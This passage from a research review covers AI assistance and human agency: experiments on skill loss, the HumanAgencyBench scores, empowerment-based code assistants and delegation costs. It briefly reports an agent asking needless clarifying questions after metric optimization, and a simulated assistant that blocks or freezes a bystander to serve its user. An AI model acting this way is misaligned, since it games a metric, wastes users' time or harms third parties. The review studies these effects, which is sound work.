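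*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. The GPT-5 group solved 57% of the last three, compared with 73% for the control group, and skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%).

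This experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with the AI could meet the second requirement by asking it for answers, so the researchers excluded 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. This left a more capable control group for comparison.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before they had access to the AI. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, 71% compared with 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The researchers also asked people how they had used the AI:

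| Group | Problems solved alone |
|---|---|
| Control group, no AI | 77% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89% |
| Used AI mainly for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% |

Asking for answers may not have caused the harm, because the groups probably differed in ability or motivation to begin with. The people who ignored the AI did better than the control group, even though neither had any help. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the three easy pretest problems, but such a short test could easily miss one.

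Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, either, and the AI disappeared without warning. Some may have skipped problems out of annoyance rather than a loss of skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) raises this concern about studies that remove AI immediately. It also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, and those without it scored 67%.

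Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and about three-quarters of this gain remained a week later. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a work task were no worse at answering questions about the task afterward, and less educated participants did slightly better.

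The results may differ because the AI replaced different work in each experiment. It solved fractions for the math students, who needed that practice. In the essay experiment, students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so they may have had more time to learn the facts on the test. How students used the AI also seems to matter. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains in test scores, while those who had the AI do the work lost their gains in essay quality when they wrote without it.

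None of these experiments lasted long enough to show a permanent loss of skill. The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopies. After clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods, that only 19 doctors took part and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. To find out whether skills decline, researchers would need to randomly assign access to AI and test people without it months later.

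### Scoring models on support for agency

Testing users without an agent takes time, so some researchers test the agent's behavior instead. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They tested 25 language models on six behaviors they think support this capacity, using 500 simulated requests for each behavior.

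| Behavior | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
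| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with 10 points, and an AI judge deducts points for specific faults. For example, a reply loses 7 points if it gives the answer to a student who asked only for guidance. This test is fair because the student has said what kind of help they want.

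The average of the six scores is harder to interpret. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. The behaviors can also conflict, because respecting a strange preference means following the user's wishes and declining to make a decision means going against them. A user who asks for a recommendation after weeks of thinking about two job offers may be using their agency quite well.

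People disagree about these judgments too. When 468 people rated some of the replies, the agreement between one person's ratings and the average of the others' was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI judge agreed more closely with the average rating, at 0.58, but an average of such varied opinions is not a very firm standard.

The benchmark is still useful for noticing changes. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A developer who saw this drop could check whether it was intentional and whether it affected real users. The benchmark can't measure the effect on users, because it scores single replies to simulated people.

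Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers shouldn't use the scores as optimization targets. A model trained to score well on clarifying questions might start asking needless ones, as Cursor's agent did.

### Rewarding an assistant for widening people's options

An empowerment objective rewards an assistant for increasing a person's influence over what happens next. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this objective so that an assistant could help without having to guess the person's goal.

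Researchers usually define empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions *A* and the later state of the world *S*:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about what will happen, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once you know what the person did. Suppose someone picks one of four doors at random, and each leads to a different room. Their choice determines where they end up, so their empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot carries them to the same room whichever door they pick, their empowerment is 0, even if that room is their favorite.

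Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted this idea for code suggestions. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. To find the stopping points, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each next token in existing code, then kept the longest stretch for which the product of these probabilities stayed above a threshold.

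In the version that people tested, the threshold was 1/16, or 6.25%. If each of the next 10 tokens has a probability of 90%, their product is about 35%, so the assistant learns to suggest all 10. If the eleventh has a probability of 10%, the product falls to about 3.5%, so the suggestion ends after the tenth token.

Eighteen programmers tried Empower and an ordinary assistant limited to short suggestions. They said they would enjoy using Empower more in 78% of cases. They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. But because Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, each person accepted fewer from it, about 17 compared with 21. They deleted less of the code they accepted from Empower, though, about 10 characters per suggestion compared with 13.

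For simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues used a measure that includes the work of checking. An incorrect program scores 0, and a correct one scores:

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program scores 0.86 if the user had to read 1,000 suggested tokens and write 100, but 0.58 if they had to read 5,000. An assistant can't improve this score just by getting people to accept code that doesn't work.

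However, a predictable choice can still matter. Most programmers might leave a privacy setting on its default, but one who needs to change it could miss it if the assistant fills it in. A beginner may also need to practice the routine code that Empower writes for them.

Giving one person more control can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed two simulated people, a user and a bystander, in a small grid and trained assistants to help the user. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, one trained to empower the user reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one case, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of that goal.

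When the assistant could freeze the bystander, training it to act on the user's inferred goal reduced the bystander's control in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% when it was trained to empower the user. Rewarding the assistant for both people's control often helped the bystander, but the user lost some reward. Designers would have to decide how much each person's control should count.

People sometimes want fewer options, too. A gambler may ask an app to block every betting site, and Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that tried to keep as many options open as possible would work against both of them.

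### When people want to delegate

Many people use an agent because they don't want to make every decision or keep every skill. Someone who asks an assistant to book a hotel may be glad never to compare hotels again, so testing how well they can do it alone would be a poor measure of whether the assistant was good for them. Losing a skill matters more when the person wanted to learn it, might lose access to the agent, or has to catch its mistakes.

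Questions and confirmations also take time. Suppose an assistant guesses wrong on one request in 50, and each mistake takes 10 minutes to fix. Fixing mistakes then takes an average of 12 seconds per request, so a question that takes 30 seconds to answer isn't worth asking. If the assistant guesses wrong on one request in 10, the average is a minute, and the question is worth asking.

Making AI help harder to get may protect users' skills. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when help was easier to get, and that those who asked for help did worse once the AI was taken away. They may have asked because they were already struggling, so this doesn't prove that the help harmed them. A small delay before the answer might be reasonable in a math course, but it would only irritate an accountant who needs a formula.

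Designers can often let users choose how much help they get. A student could turn on hints for algebra and keep full answers for formatting a bibliography. But people can misjudge how much practice they need, and may forget that they made the choice. An app could ask again at the start of each term and let the student try a few problems alone before deciding.

People who delegate a task also keep more freedom if they can take it back. Researchers could interrupt an agent halfway through planning a trip, ask the user to change the hotel or finish the booking alone, and record how long the user takes. A user who can't find out what the agent has already booked may be able to stop the agent but not take over the task.
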